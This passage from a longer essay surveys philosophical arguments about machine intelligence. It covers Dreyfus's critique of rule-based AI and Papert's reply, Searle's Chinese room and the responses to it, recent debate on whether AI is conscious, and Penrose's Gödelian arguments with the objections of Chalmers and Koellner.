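While Lucas argued from a theorem about what machines can prove, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, argued from things that people do without any mathematics, such as following a conversation or spotting a friend in a crowd. He held that people do these things without following explicit rules, and that digital computers, which have to follow such rules, would never do them well. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation where his brother Stuart worked on computers, recruited Dreyfus to evaluate the AI programme led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early success with quicksilver had convinced them that they could turn lead into gold.

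### Intelligence as explicit rules

Newell, Simon and their colleague J.C. Shaw wanted to express intelligence as rules for manipulating symbols. Their Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard logic text. It used heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often shorten a search but do not guarantee success. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared its current state with the goal, chose an operation that would reduce the difference, and repeated these steps until it reached the goal. They illustrated the method with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The parent needs a car to cover the distance, the car needs a battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so the parent's first step is to contact the shop.

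Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced this programme back to Plato, who on his reading denied that cooks and poets have knowledge because they cannot state what they know as explicit instructions. Dreyfus thought that AI researchers were confident because they made four assumptions:

- The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in separate steps, with something like on/off switches.
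- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information.
- The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can express all knowledge, including practical skill.
- The ontological assumption is that everything relevant about the world comes down to a set of facts, each independent of the others and of the situation.

Against the biological assumption, Dreyfus cited evidence that neurons also carry information in continuous quantities, such as how often they fire. He added that even if the brain were digital, it might be nothing like the programs Newell and Simon wrote. It might be a vast network of randomly connected neurons, which a computer could simulate without heuristic rules.

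Dreyfus argued against the psychological assumption using Newell and Simon's own data. They had asked people to think aloud while solving logic problems, and compared the transcripts with the steps their program took. At one point a person went back and corrected an earlier step, and nothing in the program corresponded to this. Where the program took steps the person had not mentioned, Newell and Simon suggested that the person might have taken them unconsciously. Dreyfus objected that they were treating their theory as evidence for itself.

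The epistemological assumption is harder to refute, because rules can describe a process that does not follow them. Dreyfus's example was a chemical solution settling into equilibrium. A computer can calculate the result from equations, but the chemicals reach it without solving any. In the same way, rules might reproduce what a skilled person does even if the person uses none.

### Relevance, ambiguity and the body

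Dreyfus's account of skill begins with how people notice what matters. A chess player in one of the transcripts says "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then starts working through possible moves. Dreyfus thought the player could not have spotted it by checking every piece. In his view, the player keeps the rest of the board at the edge of awareness, and this makes one area look promising. He called noticing such an area "zeroing in" and working through moves "counting out", and held that computers could only count out.

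Dreyfus thought the difficulty was worse outside games. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past results, but it might also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine would never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race. Rules for what to ignore would not help, he argued, because the machine would need further rules for when to apply them. The General Problem Solver had avoided this regress only because its programmers had sorted the permitted operations into essential and inessential by hand.

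Language also seemed circular, because the meaning of each word depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings have to be settled too. Dreyfus borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation. A boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know that the pen is a playpen because they know how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out, and that the idea of giving it an encyclopedia was hopeless.

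By 1972 Dreyfus was putting more emphasis on the body. He argued that intelligence depends on the body, and he accused the tradition from Plato to Descartes of treating it as an obstacle to reason. In his view, people have needs and can move about and handle things, so the world they encounter already matters to them and they do not have to work out the significance of isolated facts.

### The forecasts and what happened

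Dreyfus enjoyed collecting his opponents' predictions. The table sets some of them beside his own.

| Forecast | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion by 1967 | Simon, 1957 | Thirty years late: Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important theorem by 1967 | Simon, 1957 | Missed; a program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since 1933, in 1996, and AI systems now prove major theorems |
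| A computer will write music that critics value by 1967 | Simon, 1957 | Missed; in 1997 an audience mistook a piece by David Cope's program for Bach |
| Most psychological theories will take the form of programs, or of statements about programs, by 1967 | Simon, 1957 | Missed, though Dreyfus conceded in 1972 that psychology had moved that way |
| Machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory by 1963 | Herbert Gelernter, 1960 | Missed |
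| A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person in 3 to 15 years | Scientists quoted in *Life*, 1970 | Missed |
| Digital computers will make only slight progress at games like chess and go | Dreyfus, 1965 | Wrong: computers beat the best players at chess in 1997 and at go in 2016 |
| Digital computers will not translate natural language well or cope with open-ended everyday situations | Dreyfus, 1965 | Right for decades about hand-written rules, wrong about digital computers |

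Simon was right that a digital computer would beat the world champion, but Deep Blue did not play as people do. It examined up to 200 million positions a second, while Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a person examines well under 100 for a whole move. Dreyfus had conceded that only experiment could show how far fast calculation would go, but guessed that the limit was near. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network picks out promising moves, and the program then calculates ahead from those. A digital computer can therefore do something much like Dreyfus's zeroing in followed by counting out.

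In translation, the hand-written rules that Dreyfus criticised never worked well. From about 1990 researchers replaced them with statistics drawn from large collections of translated text, and Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016. Writing out common sense by hand did not work well either. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to enter everyday knowledge by hand as logical statements, but after decades of work and millions of entries it still lacked the common sense of a child. Language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, now handle Bar-Hillel's sentence easily.

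### Papert's rebuttal and the chess game

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote the most detailed early reply. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) separated three claims that Dreyfus tended to conflate: that computers have some limit, that AI research had stagnated, and that existing programs were already close to that limit. The first matters little unless someone can say where the limit is. Papert denied the second and pointed out that Dreyfus had relied on an anthology of the field's earliest papers. On the third, Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from very small machines, without asking what one with a million times the capacity might do.

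Papert also identified two recurring mistakes. One was to compare computers with a superhuman human. The machine at the races will sometimes overlook the decisive fact, but so will any human gambler. The other was to treat a procedure as impossible because Dreyfus could not think of one. Papert answered the argument about context with a pair of equations:

x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Neither equation fixes x or y by itself, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1. Things that depend on each other can therefore be computable, and programmers routinely handle such cases.

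Dreyfus had also made mistakes about the programs. He wrote that computers played draughts (checkers) better than chess because a program could explore every possibility in draughts up to twenty moves ahead. Papert showed that this was absurd. With only five legal moves in each position, there would be 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion, and a computer checking a million a second would need about three years to choose one move.

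The dispute is best known for a chess game that Dreyfus lost badly in 1967 to a program by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT. Papert arranged the game because Dreyfus had written in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with that quotation as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. That is true of the quoted sentence, but in the same report he concluded that significant progress in such areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort" and wrote that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as significant progress. If it did, Dreyfus's way of locating the limit was unreliable. If only a world champion would count, Dreyfus had no grounds for calling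 researchers deluded when they hoped for ordinary human ability.

Papert won most of these exchanges, but his own view of how AI would advance has held up less well. He thought intelligence came from knowledge and well-defined operations on it, so he saw the main obstacles as shortages of money and talented people. He was right that intelligent systems would have to be large. But he dismissed as romantics those who expected intelligence to emerge from "randomly connected, self-organizing" machines. Today's neural networks start with random connection strengths and acquire their abilities through training.

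### How a 2014 study graded Dreyfus

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known cases, including Dreyfus's 1965 report and Searle's Chinese room. They judged Dreyfus very prescient. He had correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, often for the right reasons: ambiguity in language, the importance of context, unconscious processes in recognition, and the difference between how people and programs work. They were impressed partly because he was an outsider to AI. Leading experts wrote the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. They expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. Their proposal looked more reliable than Dreyfus's report by every reasonable measure,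 but its predictions turned out far worse.

The study criticized Dreyfus for pushing his predictions to extremes. He had written that the boundary might be near, and that researchers could do "nothing directly toward building machines which will be intelligent" until they had non-digital machines. By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The study also rejected his later statement that he had never claimed AI achievements were impossible.

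A forecaster who answers "not soon" to every question about a slow-moving field will be right for a long time, so one success does not show a good method. Dreyfus deserves more credit than such a forecaster because he named particular obstacles, and researchers did run into them. Still, the pioneers' missed deadlines are weak evidence that human-level AI is impossible, because people seem to be bad at predicting when it will arrive. Armstrong and colleagues found 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, and those by experts looked no different from those by non-experts. Over a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction.

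This verdict came in 2014, before large language models. The study could still say that machines had not successfully completed the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal, but machines now use language and form abstractions well enough to do much skilled work. Progress since then has strengthened Dreyfus's case against hand-written rules, because it came largely from giving them up. It has also made his claim that digital computers would not be enough look much weaker than it did in 2014.

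### Do neural networks vindicate Dreyfus?

Dreyfus's defenders can reply that neural networks are what he said was missing. He distinguished simulated networks from heuristic programs in 1972, and in 1988 he and his brother Stuart described AI as a contest between two schools. One used logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other simulated interacting neurons and took learning as its model. The second school has since produced the systems that handle language and images.

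A neural network consists of many simple units. Each multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired one and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, so nobody has to write a rule about boxes and pens. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, and revises each list in stages according to the surrounding words, so "pen" gets different numbers in a story about a toy box than in one about ink. The circle that worried Dreyfus does not arise, because the model doesn't have to determine the meaning of one word before it can start on the others.

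Dreyfus's thesis has held up well as an engineering claim about hand-written rules. People did not get computers to use language by stating what speakers know, and even the engineers who build a language model cannot restate its knowledge as a list of rules.

But the network's units also follow rules, which are about multiplying and adding numbers rather than about pens, and an ordinary digital computer carries them out exactly. Many networks run well with each weight rounded to one of 256 values or fewer, so they do not depend on the continuous quantities that Dreyfus found in the brain. He was wrong to write that a digital computer "by definition lacks this ambiguity tolerance".

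The mistake comes from an ambiguity in the epistemological assumption. The assumption can mean that people can state all their knowledge as rules that someone else could apply, or only that some formal procedure produces the same behaviour. Dreyfus gave good reasons to doubt the first claim, but only the second matters to mechanism, and a trained network is such a procedure. The ontological assumption has a similar ambiguity. A computer must store its input as separate symbols, but those symbols need not stand for facts that keep the same meaning in every situation.

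Dreyfus conceded the main point to mechanism in 1965, when he accepted that the brain obeys physics and chemistry and that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical process. He objected that nobody knew the brain's equations and that solving them would take far too long. As he saw it, researchers could either write rules for intelligent behaviour, which would not work, or simulate the brain in physical detail, which was not practical. Training a network on examples is a third option, which borrows the general idea of connected neurons but leaves out nearly all of the brain's chemistry.

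More of Dreyfus's argument about the body survives. The success of language models shows that a system without a body can acquire much of people's knowledge of the world from what they write. But those people have bodies, so it does not show that the knowledge could have arisen without any. Physical skill has been harder for machines, though they have acquired some. In 1967 Dreyfus doubted that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play table tennis. In 2024 DeepMind reported a robot arm that beat every beginner it played and about half of the intermediate players, but lost to all the advanced ones.

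Schuering and Schmid offer another defence of Dreyfus in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024). They conclude that systems combining learning with explicit rules nearly, but not quite, refute him. In their view, such systems display common sense and ethical reasoning in an "almost imposter-type way", because they predict what to do without knowing what they are doing. A mechanist could answer that prediction may be part of how people know things too. The defence also gives up Dreyfus's claim about performance. He had argued that computers would fail at certain tasks because they could not deal with relevance and context, but a system that succeeds at those tasks has dealt with them somehow. His arguments about chess and translation do not answer the separate question of whether such a system understands what it is doing.

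## Searle, 1980: running a program is not understanding

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, was willing to suppose that digital computers would succeed at following stories and conversations, where Dreyfus expected them to fail. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running the right program would not by itself make a computer understand questions, even if it answered them as well as a person does. He opposed what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to weak AI, which uses computers only as tools for studying the mind.

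### The man in the room

Searle's example was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people who hear this say he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer, because it contained a general description of what happens in restaurants.

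Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing such a program's work by hand. Someone locks him in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules identify the Chinese characters only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the first batch describes restaurants, the second is a story and the third contains questions about the story. In time, nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker. He answers questions about English stories equally well. He understands those stories, but not a word of the Chinese.

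In the Chinese case, Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program. He concluded that if this doesn't make him understand Chinese, it doesn't make a computer understand it either. Schank's program was only an example, since a person could follow any other program in the same way.

### Three premises

Ten years later Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, set the argument out with three premises:

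1. Programs are formal. They consist of rules for manipulating symbols, and the rules take no account of what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. People's thoughts are about things, such as hamburgers or the last election.
3. Manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough, by itself, to give them meaning.

It follows that running a program is not enough to give anything a mind. Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which the room is meant to support. Searle thought this premise was close to true by definition, but he also argued for it. In the room, he could treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game while someone at the window reads them as stock market predictions. Nothing about the symbols determines which reading is right, so in his view any meaning they have comes from the people who use them.

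But an outsider could also interpret the firing of someone's neurons as chess moves, and that person's thoughts would still be about whatever they were about before. So the possibility of other interpretations doesn't show that a system has no meaning of its own. Searle needs another difference between brains and computers, and he proposed a biological one. He held that brains cause understanding as other organs cause digestion or lactation, and that simulating a cause does not produce its effect, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. This comparison works if understanding is like rain, but not if it is more like arithmetic, because a computer that simulates a pocket calculator does real arithmetic.

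### The systems reply

Searle had tried the example on AI researchers, and he labelled their replies by where he had heard them. Researchers at Berkeley told him that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. This is an objection to the third premise, because if the system understands, then following the right formal rules was enough for understanding.

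Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and the symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be just a part of him, and since he still understands no Chinese, Searle argued, the system can't either. He added that one can also describe the stomach as processing information, but nobody wants to conclude that stomachs understand things.

The first answer assumes that no part of a person can understand something that the person doesn't, which is less obvious than it sounds. If someone asks the man in English whether the customer in the Chinese story ate the hamburger, he has no idea, but if they ask him in Chinese, he gives the right answer. He has two sets of abilities with almost no connection between them, and the dispute is about whether the second set amounts to understanding. Searle considered this version too, and replied that the Chinese part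 of the man knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the man knows about the symbols, and Searle's opponents think the system knows more than the man does.

Searle complained that his opponents just insist that the system understands, and he was right that they had not proved it. But he was offering a counterexample to strong AI, and the room is a counterexample only if nothing in it understands Chinese. His main reason for saying that nothing does is that the alternative seems absurd. Picturing one man with a rule book may exaggerate the absurdity. A language model that uses 100 billion weights does about one multiplication per weight for each word or part of a word it produces. A person doing one multiplication a second would need over 3,000 years to get to the first word. This is a reason not to put much trust in anyone's intuitions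 about such a system, though it doesn't show that the system would understand anything.

### Robots and simulated brains

Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it could see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle noticed that people who make this suggestion accept the third premise, because they agree that symbols need more than formal rules. They question whether the first premise describes enough of the machine. The program is formal, but the robot also has causal connections with the things its symbols stand for.

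Searle replied by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. As before, the man's lack of understanding doesn't settle whether the robot understands. Even if it does, Searle's conclusion still holds as he worded it, because the program needed the camera and limbs. But this does little to support anti-mechanism, because the robot would still be a computer with a camera and limbs attached.

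Others, at Berkeley and MIT, proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker. If the computer running it doesn't understand Chinese, they asked, why think the speaker does? This reply uses the second premise against the third. The speaker's thoughts have meaning, and if that meaning comes from the pattern of firing, then form is enough for meaning.

Searle imagined a man operating a set of water pipes, with a valve for every connection between neurons. The man turns the valves following the program, and Chinese answers come out, but neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states. He called it an empirical question whether a different chemistry could have this power, and allowed that Martians might think with brains made of other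 materials. But he never identified the power, and until someone does, nobody can check whether a silicon chip has it.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought the argument might work against traditional AI but not against large neural networks. Searle answered with a "Chinese gym", a hall of English speakers who each do the job of one unit in a network. (The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had used a similar idea in a 1961 story, in which a stadium full of people translate a sentence from Portuguese without knowing the language.) One man could do all the gym's calculations in turn, and if he would learn no Chinese from doing them, Searle saw no reason to think the gym would. The change from hand-written rules to trained networks doesn't affect Searle's argument, though it undid much of Dreyfus's case against digital computers.

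The Churchlands also compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic. Searle said the comparison fails because electromagnetism has physical effects, while symbols considered as pure form have none. He added that if the Churchlands meant the physics of the hardware, they had given up strong AI, which holds that the hardware doesn't matter. But Searle left out a third possibility, that understanding depends on the pattern in which a computer's physical states cause one another when it runs a program. A defender of strong AI can say this because many different materials can have the same pattern.

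### No limit on performance

Searle's argument supports a claim about understanding, and he assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect, so a machine that did every job better than every human would not refute it. He also wrote in 1990 that he had not tried to prove that computers cannot think. He said that brains are computers in a broad sense and that whether people could build other thinking systems was "up for grabs".

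Armstrong and colleagues, whose 2014 study rated Dreyfus so highly, concluded that because Searle's thought experiment puts no limit on what AI can do, it seems "useless for AI predictions". They also thought it would not persuade anyone who lacked Searle's intuitions, for instance that the room only shuffles symbols while people do something more. They did manage to extract three predictions from the rest of his paper:

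- Philosophical progress on the gap between symbols and meaning may help people design better AI.
- Researchers who credit simple symbol-manipulating programs with understanding will not succeed with that approach.
- Other things being equal, a project that builds AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only what the mind does.

Armstrong and colleagues judged the first two predictions correct because researchers had moved away from hand-written symbolic programs, and they thought it was too early to judge the third. The verdict on the first seems generous, since researchers moved to neural networks mainly because the networks worked better, not because of philosophical arguments about meaning. The third prediction looks worse now than it did in 2014, since the AI systems that do skilled work run on ordinary digital chips, though few people have seriously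 tried the alternative. It also wasn't quite Searle's prediction. To derive it, Armstrong and colleagues had to assume that it would be harder for a machine without understanding to perform well, but the man in Searle's room performs perfectly without understanding.

### Intelligence without experience

Searle later applied the argument to consciousness, and the recent debate has mostly been about that. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, wrote the prize-winning essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (January 2026). He accepted that AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways, but argued that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. His position, like Searle's, is called biological naturalism. As Ball reports in *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn't conscious*, Seth thinks that a brain's activity may be inseparable from the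 material it is made of. Living things also have to keep themselves alive, so they have something at stake. Seth does not claim that non-living matter could never be conscious.

In October 2026, Seth made the case in *Nature* with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block, whom Searle had thanked for his help in 1980. *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* (Seth, Block and Tononi, 2026) concluded that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is. By intelligence they meant doing things, or performing functions. According to Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, they gave three kinds of reason: intelligence and consciousness are different, there are grounds for doubting that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and on some theories consciousness depends on what a system is made of.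 They also pointed out that people are tempted to see a mind in a fluent chatbot but not in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Their conclusion is more cautious than Searle's. He thought he had a proof about every possible program, whereas they weigh theories and evidence to judge what is likely. That makes their view easier to revise, and it doesn't depend on intuitions about a man in a room. It is also narrower, since a machine might understand Chinese without feeling anything.

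Steve Fleming, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, objects to the definition of intelligence. If it covers every function a system can perform, then anything researchers could measure in a machine counts as more intelligence and nothing counts as a sign of consciousness. Fleming points out that the science of human consciousness has advanced by comparing conscious with unconscious processing, which has linked consciousness to particular functions, such as making information available throughout the brain and monitoring one's own thinking. He argues that whether these functions need biology is a question for experiment, and that if they do, engineers might one day reproduce the relevant biology in silicon. His objection is strong against the first of the three reasons, but the other two don't depend on the definition of intelligence.

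The computer scientist William Rapaport gives a more thoroughly computationalist answer. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), he holds that AI will fall short of complete success only if some essential part of cognition is not computable, and that nobody has a generally accepted argument that any such part exists. He allows that the felt quality of experience may be an exception. He agrees that language models may not be intelligent, but follows Turing in thinking that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent. That seems right for someone deciding how far to rely on a chatbot's answers. But Rapaport's position does not refute Searle, who could agree that a program can compute every answer a Chinese speaker would give, because he denied only that computing the answers is the same as understanding them.

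### What could count as evidence

Searle's example assumes perfect performance, so no machine's performance can count against his conclusion. Bad performance can't support it either, because a defender of strong AI can say that the machine had the wrong program. Searle did accept that people would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person and they knew nothing else about it. He thought they should stop doing so on learning that a formal program explained the behaviour, but whether a program can explain behaviour and also produce a mind is the point in dispute.

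Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found a record of the board position inside it. When they altered the record, the model's choice of moves changed to match. This is evidence against the idea that such models only learn which symbols tend to follow which. Searle could still reply that the record is just more symbols, and he could say the same about any similar discovery.

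Research on brains seems more promising. If scientists found that people's conscious states depend on some chemical process, and that the brain could handle information the same way without it, that would support Searle and Seth. Finding that consciousness depends only on how the brain handles information, whatever the brain is made of, would count heavily against them. Seth wrote in Nautilus that without an experimentally verified account of how consciousness happens, nobody will be able to say for sure whether a machine has it.

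Such an account will be hard to test on this point. Experiments on consciousness rely largely on what people report, and all the participants have biological brains. Surgeons might one day replace a patient's neurons, a few at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job, and ask whether anything feels different. But if the chips do the same job, the patient will say no, whether or not the experience is still there.

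## Penrose, 1989 and 1994: mathematical insight and non-computable physics

Searle accepted that a program might reproduce everything a brain does, but denied that it would understand anything. Roger Penrose, an Oxford mathematician who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on black holes, holds that no program could reproduce everything a brain does. He thinks understanding affects what people can do, most clearly in mathematics, where they can establish truths that no computer could. He made this case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that if the brain obeys physical laws and no computer can do what it does, then computers cannot simulate all the physical laws.

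### A community instead of one person

Lucas had argued that he could answer every machine with a Gödel sentence. Penrose's argument was about the methods of proof that mathematicians share, which any of them can in principle learn and check, rather than what any one person can see. Replying to nine commentators on *Shadows*, Penrose (1996) complained that some of them had made his argument look silly by asking what would happen if he came across his own personal algorithm.

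This helps him answer two objections to Lucas. The first is that individual mathematicians make mistakes, but others can correct them. The second is that a program that simulated one person's brain would be hopelessly complicated, but mathematicians might hope to state the methods of proof they share.

Penrose also restricted the argument to P-sentences, his term for statements that a particular computation never halts. Goldbach's conjecture is one, because it is true exactly when a program that searches for a counterexample runs forever. Mathematicians who disagree about infinite sets nearly all agree that such a program either halts or doesn't. The restriction partly answers Avron's complaint that people have no common standard of proof, though Penrose admits that someone's views on very large sets can affect which P-sentences they accept.

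### The first argument

Penrose's first argument applies the reasoning about the halting program H to mathematicians. Suppose that their methods for showing that computations never halt amount to one procedure, A. If A is sound, there is a computation that runs forever but for which A, like H, never gives an answer. Anyone who knows that A is sound can conclude that this computation runs forever, which A cannot establish.

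Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by using "a knowably sound algorithm". The philosopher David Chalmers thinks this is correct but no threat to AI, because mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound (*Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, 1995).

Penrose tried to rule this out. He argued that the algorithm would consist of axioms and rules, and that mathematicians would not rely on rules they found dubious. They would therefore recognise every axiom as true and every rule as valid, and would know that the whole algorithm was sound. Chalmers replied that an AI program need not consist of axioms and rules. It might simulate a whole brain, take in a statement and output "yes" or "no" after a very long calculation. Logicians can always find axioms and rules that yield the statements the program accepts, but the rules may be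 as complicated as the program, and nobody could tell from reading them that they were valid.

Hilary Putnam made a similar objection, which Krajewski develops. Penrose had considered algorithms that people know and algorithms that they don't, but someone can have the complete text of a program without understanding what it does, as programmers often find with large programs. Penrose had written in 1989 that an algorithm too obscure to understand "flies in the face of what mathematics is all about", because mathematicians build proofs from simple and obvious steps. But a person can find every step obvious without knowing anything about the brain process that makes it seem so. Krajewski thinks that Penrose relied on an extra premise, that any system equivalent to human arithmetical ability must resemble an ordinary mathematical theory. Penrose's conclusion follows from that premise, but a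 mechanist has no reason to accept the premise.

Penrose also asked where such an algorithm could have come from. It would have to deal correctly with statements that standard set theory cannot prove, and our remote ancestors gained nothing from that ability. He thought it more likely that natural selection had favoured a general capacity to understand, which he believed could not be computational. But a mechanist can also say that mathematical ability is a by-product of a more general capacity, such as the capacity to learn and reason, and nothing about evolution shows that this capacity is non-computational.

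Engineers might also build the algorithm. Penrose wrote that neural networks and simulated evolution might produce robots too complicated for anyone to understand, but that the engineers would still know the methods that had produced them. This fits today's AI well. In principle those methods determine everything the robots will ever prove, so people could specify the algorithm without understanding it. But this doesn't explain how they could know that the algorithm is sound, a problem Penrose's second argument tries to get round.

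### What an ideal mathematician could consistently believe

The logician Peter Koellner has made the assumptions behind the first argument explicit. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, considers an idealised mathematician and writes K for "the idealised mathematician can prove that". He grants the anti-mechanist some very generous assumptions:

- K holds of every truth of elementary logic, including those too long for any real person to read.
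- If K holds of A and of "A implies B", it holds of B.
- Whatever K holds of is true.
- If K holds of A, then the mathematician can also prove that K holds of A.

A theory called EAT combines the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) with uncontroversial principles about truth and basic principles about what an ideal mathematician can prove. EAT proves Gödel's disjunction and refutes the claim that there is a particular machine the mathematician can prove equivalent to himself. But in 1985 William Reinhardt showed that one can add "the mathematician is equivalent to some machine" to EAT without contradiction. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved the same of a stronger statement, that the mathematician *knows* he is equivalent to some machine. Benacerraf had suggested that people might be machines without being able to find out which. These results show that his suggestion is consistent even for an ideal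 mathematician, so nobody can refute mechanism from EAT's assumptions alone.

Penrose could still add a premise, for instance that the ideal mathematician can tell whether any given system is consistent. But someone who could do that could settle every P-sentence, as Raatikainen's example of Goldbach's conjecture illustrates. No machine can settle them all, so the premise already contains the conclusion, as Koellner points out.

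### The second argument

The second argument in *Shadows* does not require anyone to examine an algorithm and see that it is sound. In the form that Penrose gave it in 1996, "I am F" is short for "the formal system F contains all the methods of proof that humans can in principle use". A mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". Adding a true statement to a sound system gives a sound system, so F′ is sound too.
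4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
6. But I have just worked out that the sentence is true, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F. Those are exactly what F′ contains, so F′ can prove it.
7. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

The same reasoning applies to every formal system, so Penrose concluded that human methods of proof do not amount to any of them.

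This argument improves on Lucas's 1968 argument, which also began by supposing that he was a particular machine. Penrose adds the supposition to the system itself, and the resulting system, F′, seems to prove its own Gödel sentence, which a sound system cannot do. Chalmers called the argument novel, found no obvious flaw in it and regretted that Penrose had buried it so deep in the book. Penrose was puzzled that none of the other eight commentators had discussed it.

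Chalmers had stated the first step as "I *know* that I am F". The conclusion of that version is only that people could never know which system they are. Even this would be awkward for AI, because scientists could then never discover the system by studying the brain. Penrose replied that the argument needs only the supposition "I am F", and so shows that people are not any such system, whether or not they could discover it.

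### The trouble with trusting oneself

Step 2 depends on the premise that my methods of proof are sound and that I know this beyond doubt. Chalmers showed that a similar premise leads to a contradiction even without assuming that people are machines, although the premise in step 2 seems harmless, since mathematicians would hardly use methods they didn't trust. Daryl McCullough, another of the commentators, had suggested the proof to Chalmers.

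Let "believe" mean "accept as established beyond doubt", and assume that a reasoner who knows basic arithmetic meets four conditions:

1. If I can establish a statement, I can also establish that I believe it.
2. I can establish that if I believe A, and believe that A implies B, then I believe B.
3. I can establish that if I believe A, then I believe that I believe A.
4. I can establish that I do not believe 0 = 1.

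Gödel's method produces a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "I do not believe S". Suppose I believed S. Then I would believe that I believe it, by the third condition, and because of the equivalence I would also believe that I don't. From these contradictory beliefs I would come to believe 0 = 1, which the fourth condition rules out. So I do not believe S. But S is equivalent to this, so I have established S, and by the first condition I can establish that I believe it, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that I don't.

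The first three conditions describe ordinary competence at reasoning, so Chalmers blames the fourth. He concludes that people may well be sound, but cannot know it beyond doubt. If he is right, Penrose blamed the wrong assumption when he reached his contradiction. Mathematicians can still trust each of their proofs and have plenty of ordinary evidence that their methods are reliable, but they cannot use "everything I can prove is true" as a step in a proof.

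Penrose answered that a reasoner can consistently trust itself if it makes only certain kinds of assertion. He imagined one that asserts all the true P-sentences and nothing else. It can privately reflect that everything it asserts is true without contradicting itself, because the sentence that leads to the contradiction in Chalmers's proof is not a P-sentence, so the reasoner never has to assert or deny it.

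The example works, but it doesn't rescue the second argument. F′ contains what I could prove from the assumption that I am F. To accept that F′ is sound, I have to trust my proofs of statements such as "if I am F, then this computation never halts". Those statements are about me as well as a computation, so they are not P-sentences, and the self-trust that Penrose showed to be safe does not cover them. If I extend that trust to all my private reasoning, Chalmers's contradiction arises again there.

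Krajewski makes a simpler reply. Suppose my methods amount to a system T, and I know my methods are sound. I may still not know that T is sound, because I may not know that my methods are T. Without that knowledge I cannot establish T's Gödel sentence, so there is no contradiction.

### Attempts to make the argument precise

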